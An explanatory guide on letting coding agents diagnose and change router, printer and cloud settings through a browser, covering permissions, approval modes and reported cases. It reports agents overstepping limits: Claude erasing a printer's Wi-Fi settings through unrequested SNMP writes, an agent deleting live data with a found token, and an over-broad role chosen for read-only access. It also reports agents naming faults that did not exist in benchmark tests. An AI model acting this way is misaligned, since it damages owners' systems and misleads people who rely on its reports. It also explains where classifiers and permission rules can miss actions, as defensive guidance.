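# Coding agents that repair live device configuration through a web browser: procedure, permissions and risks

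## How a coding agent reads and changes a device's settings through a browser

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, where it acts, reads the result and acts again. Its basic tools are a command shell and a file editor. Several products now add a browser tool, which lets the agent open web pages, read them, click and type. Most routers, firewalls, printers and cloud services have an admin interface, a set of web pages where the owner configures them. An agent with a browser tool can use those pages much as the owner would. The system it configures is usually live, or "in production", which means that people depend on it at that moment.

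Suppose someone tells the agent that the office printer keeps vanishing from the laptops. The agent opens the router's page, checks the list of connected devices and finds that the printer's network address no longer matches the one stored on the laptops. It proposes giving the printer a fixed address. When the person agrees, the agent opens the form, enters the address, clicks Save and reloads the page to check whether the entry was saved.

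Evidence that agents do this comes mostly from single posts by people who tried it. Willison (2025), a software developer, had forgotten where he had set a rule for his website, so he had Claude in Chrome, a browser extension from the AI company Anthropic, look for it in his account at Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for websites. The extension found the rule in 1 minute 45 seconds and changed nothing. The blog azlabs describes a security audit in which Claude went through the roughly 30 settings pages of a TP-Link router. *I let AI fix my printer* (onlydole, 2026) describes an actual change. A Brother printer had stopped over a toner warning, and Claude opened its web interface and switched one dropdown from "Stop" to "Continue" about four minutes after the start. It is unclear from the post whether Claude used a browser tool or fetched the pages from the shell.

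### The loop

The model controls the browser only through a program that developers call a harness. The harness sends the model the person's request and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a tool call, for example to open the router's address. The harness carries out the call and returns the result, which may be the page's text or a picture of it. This repeats until the model replies in plain text with no call, which ends the job. The sample program in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* also stops after ten rounds by default, so that an agent stuck repeating itself does not run up costs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, on the company's coding agent, divides the same loop into three overlapping phases: gathering context, acting and verifying.

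Claude can return several actions in one reply, such as a click on a field, the text to type there and a request for a screenshot. The harness should run them in order and stop at the first failure. Otherwise, if the click fails, the text will go into whatever field has the cursor. On a settings form, a single reply can fill in a value and press Save, so a check once per turn could come too late. Anthropic therefore advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action.

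### Reading the page and clicking on it

A browser tool can give the model a page in three forms. The fullest is the document object model (DOM), the tree of every element the browser has built from the page's code, including hidden fields and layout boxes. It is long, and most of it is irrelevant to the job.

The accessibility tree is a shorter version of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers. It keeps each element's role, name and state and drops most of the rest. A router's setting might appear as a line with the word "checkbox", the label "Enable DHCP server" and the mark "checked". Playwright, a browser-automation tool from Microsoft that many coding agents can use, gives agents this version of the page by default. Playwright's *Snapshots* shows that each element has a short reference such as e10, which the agent sends back to click the element. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*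 returns similar text.

The third form is a screenshot. The model looks at the image and gives the pixel coordinates of a point. According to Playwright, screenshots are slower, more expensive and less exact than the tree, though it offers no measurements and its own product is built on the tree. The reasoning still holds for device settings, where one misread digit in an address makes the configuration wrong. The tree provides that digit as text, while a screenshot may blur it. For example, when Claude Code controls a Mac's screen, it shrinks an image of 3456 by 2234 pixels to about 1372 by 887 before the model receives it, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. Anthropic's developer tool for screen control has a zoom action for small print.

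An agent has to click by screen position when it can't identify a control from the accessibility tree. Playwright's *Vision Mode* gives the example of a gear icon with no name in the tree. The agent takes a screenshot and clicks where the gear appears. The panel that opens has proper labels, so the agent can go back to using element references. Agents are likely to need this method on older device pages, with their picture buttons and custom menus.

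An agent can specify a click by element reference or by screen coordinates. With a reference, the tool looks up the element and triggers it. With coordinates, the harness first scales the point up if it had shrunk the screenshot, then sends an ordinary mouse click. navan.dev's *On Computer Use* (2026) describes a runtime for whole desktops that prefers the element's number in the tree and falls back to coordinates when the application exposes nothing useful. Claude has trouble using dropdowns and scrollbars with the mouse, and Anthropic suggests keyboard shortcuts for them. Anthropic also notes that with Claude in Chrome, a JavaScript confirmation box blocks further commands until a person dismisses it. Device pages often show "Are you sure?" boxes before a restart or reset.

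The agent has to read the page again after every action, because its last reading may be out of date. Playwright's references last only until the page changes, and using an old one fails safely with an error. A click sent to coordinates has no such safeguard, so if a warning banner pushes the form down a little, the click lands on whatever now occupies that spot. The device may also have rejected the value, or changed another field to match. Playwright's *Getting Started* gives the cycle as navigate, snapshot, interact, snapshot again. Most of its tools attach the new snapshot automatically, but the model still has to use it. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked without checking, and recommends instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and judge the outcome before the next.

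Even a careful second reading of the form shows only the form's state. The printer's page displayed "Submit OK" after the dropdown change, but the test page that then printed was better evidence that the change had worked.

### Whose browser the agent uses

A browser extension lets a coding agent work in the browser a person already uses. Claude Code connects to the Claude in Chrome extension, opens new tabs in a visible window and shares the browser's logins. Anthropic says Claude Code pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and leaves that step to the person. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works similarly through the *Codex Chrome extension*, which uses the signed-in Chrome profile and by default asks before it uses a new website. This is convenient for a router because the owner can sign in and then let the agent take over.

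A separate automated browser starts with none of the person's tabs or logins. Codex has one built into its app, but as of mid-2026 OpenAI's *In-app browser* ruled out using it for signed-in pages and login forms, which excludes nearly every admin interface. jxnl.co's *Three Ways Codex Can Use a Computer* (2026), a user's guide, recommends it only for public pages and visual review, and Chrome for signed-in sites. Google's Chrome DevTools for agents gives an agent control of a Chrome browser and its debugging tools. It reached a stable release in May 2026, according to Google's *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (2026). It comes with Google's Antigravity, and Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents* explains how to add it to Codex, Copilot and others. The agent can use it to inspect the network request behind a Save button, which helps when the button appears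 to do nothing.

By default, that tool starts its own Chrome. A router that serves its page over an encrypted connection often uses a certificate it signed itself, so Chrome shows a warning page. Google provides a setting that ignores these certificate errors but advises using it with caution, because the same warning would appear if something were impersonating the router.

The choice of browser profile affects both convenience and what the agent can access. A separate profile can stay signed in, since Playwright keeps cookies and logins between sessions by default. Google's tool can also attach to a browser that is already running, which gives the agent access to all data in that profile, including open tabs and cookies, according to Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*.

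Besides reading a router's settings on its admin page, the agent can run shell commands on a laptop to see how the network behaves from there. It can use `ping` to send a small message to an address and time the reply, or a name lookup to find the address behind a name such as example.com. If a ping to an outside address succeeds but every name lookup fails, the connection is working and the fault is in name lookup. The agent can also read the laptop's logs, and the router's if the router exports them. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run, including commands that change devices.

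### What is on the other side of the page

A home router connects a local network to the internet and usually does several other jobs. Through DHCP (Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol), it assigns each device a network address for a limited time, which is how the printer in the opening example got a new one. A reservation ties one address to one device. DNS (the Domain Name System) translates names into addresses, and the router's DHCP settings normally specify which DNS server the devices use, so one wrong entry there can make the whole internet seem to be down. A firewall rule allows or blocks traffic based on its source, destination and type. Many firewalls check rules in order and apply the first one that matches, so a correct rule has no effect if an earlier rule matches the same traffic.

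The running configuration is the settings a device is using now, and the saved configuration is what it will load at its next restart. On a typical home router, the Save button changes both. On much business equipment, a change takes effect at once but is lost at the next restart or power cut unless someone saves it. It is also worth checking the setting after a restart. Claude had to change the printer's toner setting from "Stop" to "Continue" twice because the first change was lost during restarts, either because the printer had never stored it or because a reset had wiped it.

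Those restarts came from an attempt to improve on the repair. After the dropdown change, Claude used SNMP (Simple Network Management Protocol, a standard way to query and control network devices) from the shell to write zeros to settings it had not identified, which erased the printer's Wi-Fi details. onlydole had to type the Wi-Fi password on the printer's small screen three times that afternoon. Claude had cut the management path, the network connection over which a device is configured. It is easy to do the same on a router by turning off the Wi-Fi that the laptop uses, changing the router's own address, or adding a firewall rule that blocks its admin page. In each case the browser stops loading, which looks much the same as a router that is slow to restart.

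A coding agent usually also depends on the device it is configuring for its own internet access. Claude Code and Codex send a request over the internet to their makers' models at each turn of the loop, so an agent that breaks the connection can't reach the model it needs to repair it, unless the laptop has another way online. For this situation, some devices offer a timed rollback, which automatically restores the old settings if nobody confirms the new ones.

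### The browser compared with the other ways in

Device makers put settings on web pages because someone who buys a router already has a browser and may know nothing about networks. Many offer no other way to change the settings. In a Hacker News thread on *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV*, the user alfanick described owning a TP-Link router and knowing its password, but finding no usable API (application programming interface, a way for programs to send commands to a device directly). Cloud services and business software have similar gaps. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as the reason for a browser extension, and OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) also lists admin panels.

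If a device offers alternatives to the browser, they are usually an API, a command line on the device itself, and a reviewed configuration file. The file describes the settings the device should have, and a second person reads each edit before a program applies it.

| | Coverage | Precision | Record of changes | Ease of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Most settings meant for the owner; on many home devices, the only way in | Depends on reading labels and page state correctly | Often little beyond the agent's own transcript | Someone re-enters the old values or restores a backup |
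| API | Whatever the maker chose to expose | Named fields with exact values | Easy to log request by request | The agent sends back the old values, if it read them first |
| Command line | Often the widest on business equipment; rare on home routers | Exact, though a wrong command also takes effect exactly | Session log, if someone keeps it | An opposite command, or a return to the saved configuration |
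| Reviewed file | Only what the program that applies it supports | Exact, and a reader sees the difference beforehand | Full history with author and date | Someone applies the previous version |

The browser does worst on the last two columns, and the coding agent's own safeguards do not make up for it. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so a user can undo a bad edit with a couple of keystrokes. Anthropic states that these checkpoints cover only files and not actions on remote systems, so they cannot undo a change made on a router's settings page. Record-keeping is a little better, since Claude Code logs each tool use to a file on the user's computer and can also record the browser session as an animation. However, a log of clicks is less useful than a list of old and new values, unless the agent wrote the old values down.

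A browser change can also conflict with a reviewed configuration file. If a file sets the firewall rules and an agent fixes a rule on the web page instead, applying the file again may remove the fix without warning.

Clicking through web pages is a late resort for coding agents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code tries a dedicated connector for the service first, then the shell, then the browser, and finally control of the whole screen. On a Mac, screen control can view a browser window but cannot click in it. jxnl.co similarly advises Codex users to pick the narrowest tool that can finish the job. Another option for a device without an API is to write an interface for it. The TP-Link owner spent about half a day with Codex working out how the router's pages communicate with the router, and ended up with a tested Python interface. It gives him the precision of an API, but the next firmware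 update may change the undocumented scheme it relies on.

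## Giving the agent access: accounts, browser profiles and approval settings

A device applies the rights of the logged-in account, whichever route the agent takes into it. Those rights are the same whether a person or an agent clicks Save. The account is therefore the first thing to set up, before the browser, password, network and approval settings. The aim is least privilege, which means giving the account only the rights its task needs. Much of a repair is reading, which requires no right to change anything.

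### The account on the device

If the device supports it, the agent should have its own named account that works only from the local network and can view settings but not change them. If the agent then misreads a page and clicks Save, the device rejects the change. When the person has agreed to a change, they can log in to a second account with more rights and log out once the change is made, so that write access always requires a deliberate step by a person.

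UniFi, Ubiquiti's range of routers, switches and Wi-Fi access points, has accounts of this kind. Home Assistant is a home-automation program rather than a coding agent, but its users must also decide what rights to give it on UniFi equipment. Home Assistant's *UniFi Network* tells users to create a local administrator, restrict it to local access and set its rights over the operating system to "None". It recommends full read and write access but does not require it. With fewer rights, Home Assistant shows fewer controls and replaces many switches with read-only sensors. Restarting a device, cutting power to a port, generating a new Wi-Fi password and installing firmware all need administrator rights. However, the numbered steps on the same page tell users to select "Full Management", so anyone who follows only those steps will grant more access than monitoring needs.

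The *ez-unifi* add-on on skills.sh, a set of instructions and scripts that a coding agent can load, has the agent ask its user for a local account with the Super Admin or Site Admin role, and offers no weaker option. Many of its commands only list things, such as connected devices or firewall policies, but others upgrade firmware or turn off a Wi-Fi network, and a "raw" command can send any request to the router's API. An agent that only needs the list of connected devices therefore gets an account that can do all of this. The listing showed one install a week in April 2026, so the add-on is an example of a poor default but weak evidence of common practice.

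The add-on's instructions also include turning off remote access for the account to avoid multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Restricting the account to the local network is sensible because a stolen password then won't work from elsewhere on the internet. But without the second factor, anyone on the office network can use the account with just the password, and so can malware on a colleague's laptop.

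Many home routers have a single administrator login that can change everything. The owner can log in and approve each of the agent's actions, in which case the approval settings described below are the main protection. Alternatively, the owner can paste the text of the relevant pages into the conversation and make the changes by hand. This is slow, but it gives the agent no access to the router.

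Cloud services usually offer finer roles, which makes it easier to pick the wrong one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the whole cloud account, and an automatic check stopped it. A person should create the agent's account and choose its role. With Claude in Chrome, a person has to create the account anyway, because Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists creating accounts among the actions that Claude may never take.

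If the agent's account has too few rights, a menu is missing, a button is grey or the device rejects the change, and the agent may wrongly report that the device lacks the feature. Excess rights cause no symptoms until something goes wrong, but the owner can check for them beforehand by logging in with the agent's account and trying to save something harmless, such as a new label for a printer. If the router accepts the label, the account isn't read-only.

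### The browser profile

The account limits what the agent can do on the router, and the browser profile determines which other accounts it can reach. The owner's everyday profile usually gives it access to email, the bank and any cloud dashboard that is still logged in. When someone installs the Codex extension, Chrome may ask them to let it "read and change all your data on all websites", along with the browsing history from all their signed-in devices. OpenAI says Codex still applies its own confirmations and site lists, but those limits are part of OpenAI's software, and Chrome has already granted the wider access.

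A second Chrome profile, with the extension installed and a login only to the router, is an easy way to limit the agent's access. The owner has to set it up once and remember to use it. If the agent then opens another site by mistake, such as the owner's webmail, it reaches a login page instead of the inbox it would reach in the everyday profile.

Running the agent on a separate computer isolates it further. iximiuz Labs' *Coding Agent with Browser Access* runs Claude Code in a disposable virtual machine. On the laptop, the user starts a separate copy of Chrome with an empty profile in a temporary folder, opens port 9222 for remote control, and forwards that port to the virtual machine. The agent can then control this copy of Chrome, but it can't read the laptop's files or use the user's everyday logins.

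This arrangement was designed for web development, and it has two drawbacks for repairing a router. First, Chrome still runs on the laptop and can open the router's page, but the agent's shell runs in the virtual machine, so a `ping` from there tests the virtual machine's connection rather than the office network. The instructions also start Claude Code with its permission prompts turned off. That is reasonable when the agent can only damage a disposable machine, but an agent with the router's settings page open could change the router without asking.

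As a compromise, Tavares (2026), in *How I lend my computer to coding agents*, gives the agent its own standard user account on a Mac. The account has no access to external storage, and the agent gets a separate key for each code repository and a real Chrome controlled through Playwright. The shell stays on the local network, so tests run from it remain meaningful. The setup is less convenient because he has to switch to an administrator account, which he finds slow, to install updates or missing tools. He says he is no expert and only believes that the Mac's separation between users is decent.

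### Passwords and tokens

The person should type the router's password themselves. Claude Code pauses at login pages, so the password doesn't have to enter the conversation with the model. After login, the browser holds a session cookie, which the router accepts in place of the password until the cookie expires or someone logs out. Until then, the agent can do everything the account can do. Someone has to be present for each login, and many routers log users out after a few idle minutes.

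Pages behind the login can also reveal secrets, such as the Wi-Fi password, which many routers will display. OpenAI keeps no separate complete record of what Codex does in Chrome, but it does store whatever becomes part of the conversation, including page text and screenshots, so it is better to keep the agent off the wireless page unless the fault is there.

To avoid repeated logins, people store the password in a file. Users following skills.sh put the UniFi password in `.env`, a plain text settings file in the project folder. The agent can then work unattended, as can any agent later started in that folder. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic lets Claude read `.env` by default and send the credentials in it to the service they belong to. Other rules stop the agent from printing a live password into the transcript or pushing secrets to a public repository, but they don't stop it from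 using the password to change the router.

An agent with a shell may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. Cloud services often identify a program by a token, a long string that works like a password, and command-line tools store tokens in ordinary files. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, notes that desktop operating systems have no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank, the Amazon credentials file and the keys in environment variables. She writes that separate user accounts would solve this, but people do all their work in one. For companies, she suggests giving agents their own credentials, which can carry fewer permissions than those of the person who started the agent.

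Stray credentials are a risk during a repair because the agent keeps trying other methods when one fails. If its read-only account can't save a change, it could use an administrator's token stored elsewhere on the disk, and it may not recognise that its access was restricted deliberately. At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted live data using a token it had found (described later).

Claude Code has a setting that makes the agent less likely to read files outside its working folder. The first time Claude tries to do so in auto mode, Claude Code asks the person, and one of the answers makes its file tools refuse such reads from then on, in every mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files will prompt the person. A script that opens a file in a less obvious way might still get through, so a separate user account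 on the computer is safer.

When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, secrets are available while setup scripts run and are removed before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This works well for writing code, but a cloud machine normally can't reach an office router's settings page.

An exposed credential may first appear as a password in the transcript or as a `.env` file among the changes to be published. The clearest sign of misuse is a login in the device's log from an account the agent was never supposed to have.

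### Allowed sites and local addresses

Site lists restrict which pages the agent may use. When Codex asks to use a new website, the user can allow it for the current chat, allow it always or decline. OpenAI bases this permission on the host, the part of an address that names the machine, such as example.com or 192.168.1.1. Claude in Chrome also keeps a list of approved sites, and the administrator of a company plan can set an allowlist or blocklist for all its users.

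Permission for a host covers everything on it. On a router, the list of connected devices and the factory reset button usually have the same host, so a site list can't allow one and forbid the other. In a cloud dashboard, one approval may cover every website and server that the company runs. Thousands of routers also share the private address 192.168.1.1. If someone always allows that address at home and then takes the laptop to the office, the permission would presumably also apply to an office router at the same address. Allowing the address for one chat at a time avoids this and takes one extra click.

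The shell has separate network limits. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a set of restrictions enforced by the operating system, and by default these commands have no network access. Once someone turns access on, the commands can reach any address unless the person also turns on a filter, which OpenAI calls the network proxy. The filter blocks private addresses by default, and a router almost always has one. To make an exception, the user has to enter the exact address:

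```toml
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "192.168.1.1" = "allow" }
```

A wildcard pattern doesn't count as an exception, and neither does a hostname such as `router.example.com` if it resolves to a private address. These settings restrict only commands and the programs those commands start, so they don't control a browser extension.

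Network settings that are too tight can produce the same symptoms as the fault the agent is trying to find. Inside a sandbox with no network access, every connection fails even when the office's internet is fine, and an agent that doesn't allow for this may try to repair a working router. A person should run the same test in an ordinary terminal window before trusting the result. Settings that are too loose cause no error, but addresses unrelated to the job appear in the log.

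OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes another kind of limit for Codex cloud tasks. This option allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS web requests, which normally fetch information, and blocks POST, PUT and the other types, which normally send or change it. A similar filter would be an unreliable way to make a router's pages read-only, because logging in usually takes a POST and some older devices change settings in response to a GET. A read-only account is a better limit because the device itself enforces it.

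### How the approval modes work

An approval prompt is the agent software's request for a person's consent before it takes an action. Claude Code and Codex both have modes that determine when these prompts appear. The Claude Code rows below follow the list in Anthropic's permission guide, and the Codex rows follow *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page from September 2026.

| Mode | What runs without asking | Use on a live router |
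|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Reading | Best for changes, if the person doesn't allow the whole site |
| Claude Code: acceptEdits | Reading, file edits and common file commands | No advantage, since the settings aren't in files |
| Claude Code: plan | Reading, plus commands that pass an automatic check | Good for drafting a repair, though not a guarantee of read-only browsing |
| Claude Code: auto | Everything, with automatic checks | Acceptable with a read-only account |
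| Claude Code: dontAsk | Only tools approved in advance | A scheduled check that reads and reports |
| Claude Code: bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | None |
| Codex: Ask for approval | File edits and routine commands in the working folder | Best of the three, though site approval comes once per host |
| Codex: Auto-review | The same, with a second agent judging requests to go further | Acceptable with a read-only account |
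| Codex: Full access | Everything | None |

Many people never change the default approval mode. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting specifies another mode or auto mode is unavailable. It used to ask before acting, so the change may surprise people who remember the old behavior. The status bar shows the current mode, and pressing Shift+Tab once switches from auto to Manual.

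In Manual mode, a browser action can bring up a prompt with an option to allow all actions on that site for the rest of the session. On a router, choosing that option removes most of the protection. Approving each action separately is slow, and people start approving from habit, but each approval covers only one step.

In auto mode, a second model called the classifier replaces most approval prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written to allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then allows read-only actions and edits in the working folder, with a few exceptions. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which blocks actions that exceed the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from prompt injection, meaning text the agent has read and wrongly treats as an instruction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,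 Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Several of the classifier's default rules affect network repairs. They block changes to DNS records, encryption certificates and shared infrastructure, along with deployments to production. They also block commands that turn off a safety check, such as those with the flag `--insecure`. A shell command usually needs that flag to fetch a page from a router with a self-signed certificate, so the classifier can block a harmless attempt to read the router's status. The person can approve the command, but has to name the specific action and what makes it dangerous.

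The rules for Claude in Chrome mainly cover which addresses the agent opens and what data it sends out. By default, the classifier allows Claude to open an address the person has named, and blocks browser actions that could send page contents, cookies or credentials to another site. Neither the allowed nor the blocked actions include a click that saves a setting, so the classifier has to judge it from the conversation. It is unclear whether the classifier would treat the DNS field on an office router as a DNS record or as ordinary form input.

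Codex lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox but requires approval for actions outside it, such as editing a file elsewhere or using the internet. In Auto-review mode, these requests go to a separate reviewing agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the reviewer gets a compact record of the conversation, including relevant tool results, and can occasionally run read-only checks of its own. If it denies three requests in a row, Codex ends the turn. If that happens when the agent has made only one of two changes needed to repair a router, the office could be left with a configuration that nobody planned. It helps to approve the complete list of steps beforehand.

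Most actions never reach the automatic reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Skipping review is sensible for writing code, where the sandbox contains the damage, but the sandbox does not contain changes made through a router's settings page once the agent is allowed to use it.

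### Why a rule for commands may miss a click on "Apply"

Users can write rules about shell commands because the text of a command shows what it does. A Claude Code rule can require the user's approval for every command that begins with `git push`. OpenAI's Codex lets users allow commands, forbid them or require approval based on the commands' opening words. A rule could therefore stop the agent from sending a restart command to the router from the shell.

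None of these rules matches when the agent restarts the router through its web page. The agent calls the browser tool's click action, which it would also use to refresh the list of connected devices. A rule can forbid all clicks or require approval for them, but it can't distinguish a click on "Apply" from any other click.

Codex requires approval for every call to a tool labeled destructive. The label applies to the whole tool, so a general click tool has it either for every button or for none. Auto-review examines requests to use a new website, but OpenAI says it doesn't run for routine actions that the existing policy already allows. Once someone has approved the router's address, a later click on "Apply" may therefore go through without any review.

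Claude Code's classifier can check a click but may have little information about what the click will do. To keep hostile text away from the classifier, Anthropic removes tool results, including the page's text, from the requests that Claude Code itself sends it. Without those results, an element reference such as e10 doesn't show what the button does, so the classifier has to rely on the person's messages and the agent's other calls. This design protects well against malicious web pages, but it hides the button's function, which is the most important detail when the agent is repairing a device. Anthropic is moving these checks to its servers and doesn't say whether the server version also leaves out the page.

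Anthropic says that when the classifier approves a browser call in auto mode, Claude in Chrome skips its own check of whether the user has allowed that site. Claude in Chrome still runs the check if the user's permission rules block it from even one site, so a rule that blocks the company's webmail also restores the check for the router.

Plan mode has a similar gap. Anthropic designed it to stop Claude from editing source files before the person approves a plan. In the browser, Anthropic mentions prompts before Claude opens a new tab or records an animation, but not before it clicks in a page that is already open. Someone who wants the agent only to look should also give it a read-only account.

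Even on a site that the person always allows in the extension, Anthropic has Claude ask before it downloads a file, grants an authorisation or enters potentially sensitive information. On a router, it should therefore ask before downloading a backup or typing a new Wi-Fi password. A new DNS server address probably doesn't count as sensitive, so Claude may enter one without asking, even though a wrong address could take the whole office offline.

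A user can also tell the agent not to click Save until they have reviewed the form. Claude Code's classifier treats such a message as a reason to block matching actions, even those its default rules would allow. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost when Claude Code summarises older messages to save space in a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

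For a change to a live router, the safest combination is an account that can't save changes until the person logs in with more rights, and a rule that requires the person's approval before the agent uses the tool that clicks. Before the final click, the agent should state the setting's name, old value and new value in the conversation. Otherwise the person may have to approve a click on an element identified only as e10, without knowing what it does. The person should also check how many actions the request contains, since Claude in Chrome can send several at once. Although auto mode is the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

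### Logs, and withdrawing access afterwards

The agent's transcripts show what it tried to do. The router's log, if it has one, shows which changes the router accepted and which account made them. If the agent and the owner share an administrator account, their changes look the same in that log. Claude Code saves its transcripts under `~/.claude/projects/`, and in auto mode its classifier blocks the agent from writing to them, so the agent can't easily alter the record of its own actions. Codex keeps the transcripts of its automatic reviews under `~/.codex/sessions`.

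A session transcript may include any password that appeared on a page, and Anthropic warns that a browser recording shows everything visible, including account details. Someone should check both for sensitive information before sending them to a colleague or the manufacturer's support desk.

Closing the agent leaves its access in place. When a person exits Claude Code, any of the agent's tabs that contain pages stay open, so the router's settings page may still be logged in. To remove the agent's access, the person should log out of the router, which normally ends the session, and then disable the agent's account. If the router has only one login, they should change the password and check that the old one no longer works.

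The person can then clear the agent's browser permissions. The extension settings for Claude in Chrome show the approved sites and a history of permissions, and the person can revoke a site there. Adding a site to the Codex blocklist stops Codex from using it, whereas removing it from the allowlist only means that Codex will ask again. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, the ChatGPT desktop app keeps the sites for its built-in browser and those for Chrome in different parts of the settings, so there may be two lists to clear.

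The person should delete any password in a `.env` file and replace any token that the agent has used or displayed, because deleting a file doesn't invalidate copies of the token. They can also remove a temporary browser profile or virtual machine, along with its forwarded port. A missed step causes no obvious problem at first and may only show up weeks later, when a new session opens the router without asking for a login.

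### A permission table for a small office

In this example, a small office has a UniFi router at 192.168.1.1, and the person responsible for it uses Claude Code with Claude in Chrome. On a router with a single login, the agent has to use that login, so limiting what it can do depends more on the approval settings.

| | While finding the fault | While making an agreed change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
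| Router account | `agent-view`: local access only, may view network settings | `agent-change`: local access only, may change network settings, no rights over the operating system | Disable both accounts |
| Browser | Separate Chrome profile with no other logins | The same profile | Log out of the router and delete the profile |
| Password | The person types it | The person types the second account's password | Check that no file contains either password |
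| Sites | 192.168.1.1, for this session | 192.168.1.1, one action at a time | Remove it from the approved sites |
| Laptop files | Working folder only | Working folder only | Leave the restriction on |
| Shell | `ping`, name lookups and reading logs | The same tests, and no commands that change the router | Remove any rules added for the job |
| Approval | Manual, or auto because the account can't save | Manual, with the old and new values stated before each Save | Return to the usual mode |
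| Log | Transcript | Transcript, plus a note of each old and new value | Compare the note with the router's log |

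## Finding the fault without changing anything

An agent with a read-only account can read the settings, run tests from the laptop and work out which setting is causing the fault. It should finish with a diagnosis that a person can check, giving the setting, its current value and the evidence that this value is the cause.

### The read-only procedure

1. Write down the symptom: which devices have it, what fails, when it began and what changed shortly before.
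2. Copy the present settings from the relevant pages into a text file, with the time.
3. Test from the shell, one layer at a time.
4. Read the admin pages that match the layer where the tests start to fail.
5. List at least two explanations that fit every result so far.
6. Name a test that would come out differently under each explanation, and run it if it changes nothing.

The wording of the symptom measurably affects the diagnosis. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents, one of them Claude Code, on trouble tickets about emulated networks. If the network had a real fault, the agents usually found it, even when the ticket blamed the wrong device. They did worse on 72 tickets that reported a fault in a healthy network. Claude Code named a fault in 11% of the runs it answered, and SADE, an agent with extra diagnostic playbooks, did so in 24%. In those cases,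 the agents had generally disproved the reported symptom but kept probing until they found a harmless oddity and called it the cause.

Vague tickets made this much worse. When the writer was unsure of the cause and gave no addresses or device names, Claude Code gave no answer in about half of the runs and named a fault in 74% of the rest. Tseng and colleagues conclude that checkable detail matters more than the writer's confidence, but their figures for Claude Code don't fully support this. Its rate of naming a fault rose from 7% to 51% when a ticket kept its addresses but no longer made a firm accusation or asked for a particular repair. A definite claim, even a wrong one, may be easier to test and reject. So the person writing the ticket should give addresses, names and times, mention any suspicion, and tell the agent that "the router is fine" is an acceptable answer.

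The agent reads the settings before running tests because some of the evidence is short-lived. Many routers keep their log in memory and lose it when they restart, and the list of connected devices changes on its own.

Testing by layers works because a connection depends on several steps in order: the laptop has to reach the router, the router has to reach the internet, a DNS server has to turn the name into an address, and the service at that address has to accept the connection. The tools in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) include `ping`, a route trace, an attempt to open a connection and a timed web request. The first test that fails indicates which admin page to read. If name lookups fail, for example, the agent should read the DHCP and DNS pages.

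Atomic Object's *Blocked by Unifi* describes a developer doing this by hand. Connections from home to a code-hosting service kept hanging. Simpler and simpler connections failed in the same way, but name lookups worked. The developer then connected through the company's VPN, an encrypted tunnel that hides the traffic from the home router. Every attempt succeeded, so the hosting service was not at fault. The router's security threats page showed that the router had misclassified the developer's connections as a scan and was blocking the service's addresses one after another.

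The developer's own tests probably helped prolong the block, since each burst looked like more scanning. An agent can retry much faster than a person, so it should leave gaps between repeated tests. It should also read the router's security log early if a fault comes and goes.

### Three reported cases

A few published accounts describe agents doing this kind of work. Each covers a single success, reported by its author without an independent check. They show that such a diagnosis is possible, but not how often it fails.

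Willison used a browser agent to find the Cloudflare setting that let other websites load files from one folder of his site. The search took 1 minute 45 seconds. He had first suspected Amazon's storage service, then Cloudflare. He signed in himself and described the symptom and his suspicion. The agent gave him the name of the rule and the menu path to it, even though he had given the folder's name slightly wrong. He would recognise the setting on sight, so this was easier than diagnosing an unknown fault. He watched the agent throughout and remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents because of prompt injection.

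The TP-Link audit in azlabs' *I Audited My TP-Link Router With Claude* took about 8 minutes with Google's Chrome DevTools. The router was working, and the author came away with four recommended changes:

- encrypt the connection to the admin interface;
- allow the newer WPA3 Wi-Fi security alongside WPA2;
- turn off WPS, which pairs devices by button or PIN;
- turn off SIP ALG, a feature that can disrupt internet phone calls.

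The post also lists settings that looked wrong but were worth keeping. UPnP, which lets devices open router ports automatically, was on. Two ports were open, both for Tailscale, a private-network program that the author uses and that would have run more slowly without them. An agent that knew only general security advice might have recommended turning UPnP off. The audit relied on the settings pages, and the post mentions no test of the router's behavior. According to the settings page, for example, the router ignored pings from the internet, but nobody seems to have tried one from outside.

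For comparison, rentierdigital's *Docker 29 Broke My VPS* describes a repair that needed no browser. Claude Code, working from the author's Mac, connected to a rented server over SSH, an encrypted remote command line. A web application on the server was unreachable although all its programs were running. Claude Code read the log of Traefik, the program that passes visitors on to the application, and found the same error repeated every second. Docker, the software that runs the server's programs, had been updated and now rejected Traefik's outdated requests.

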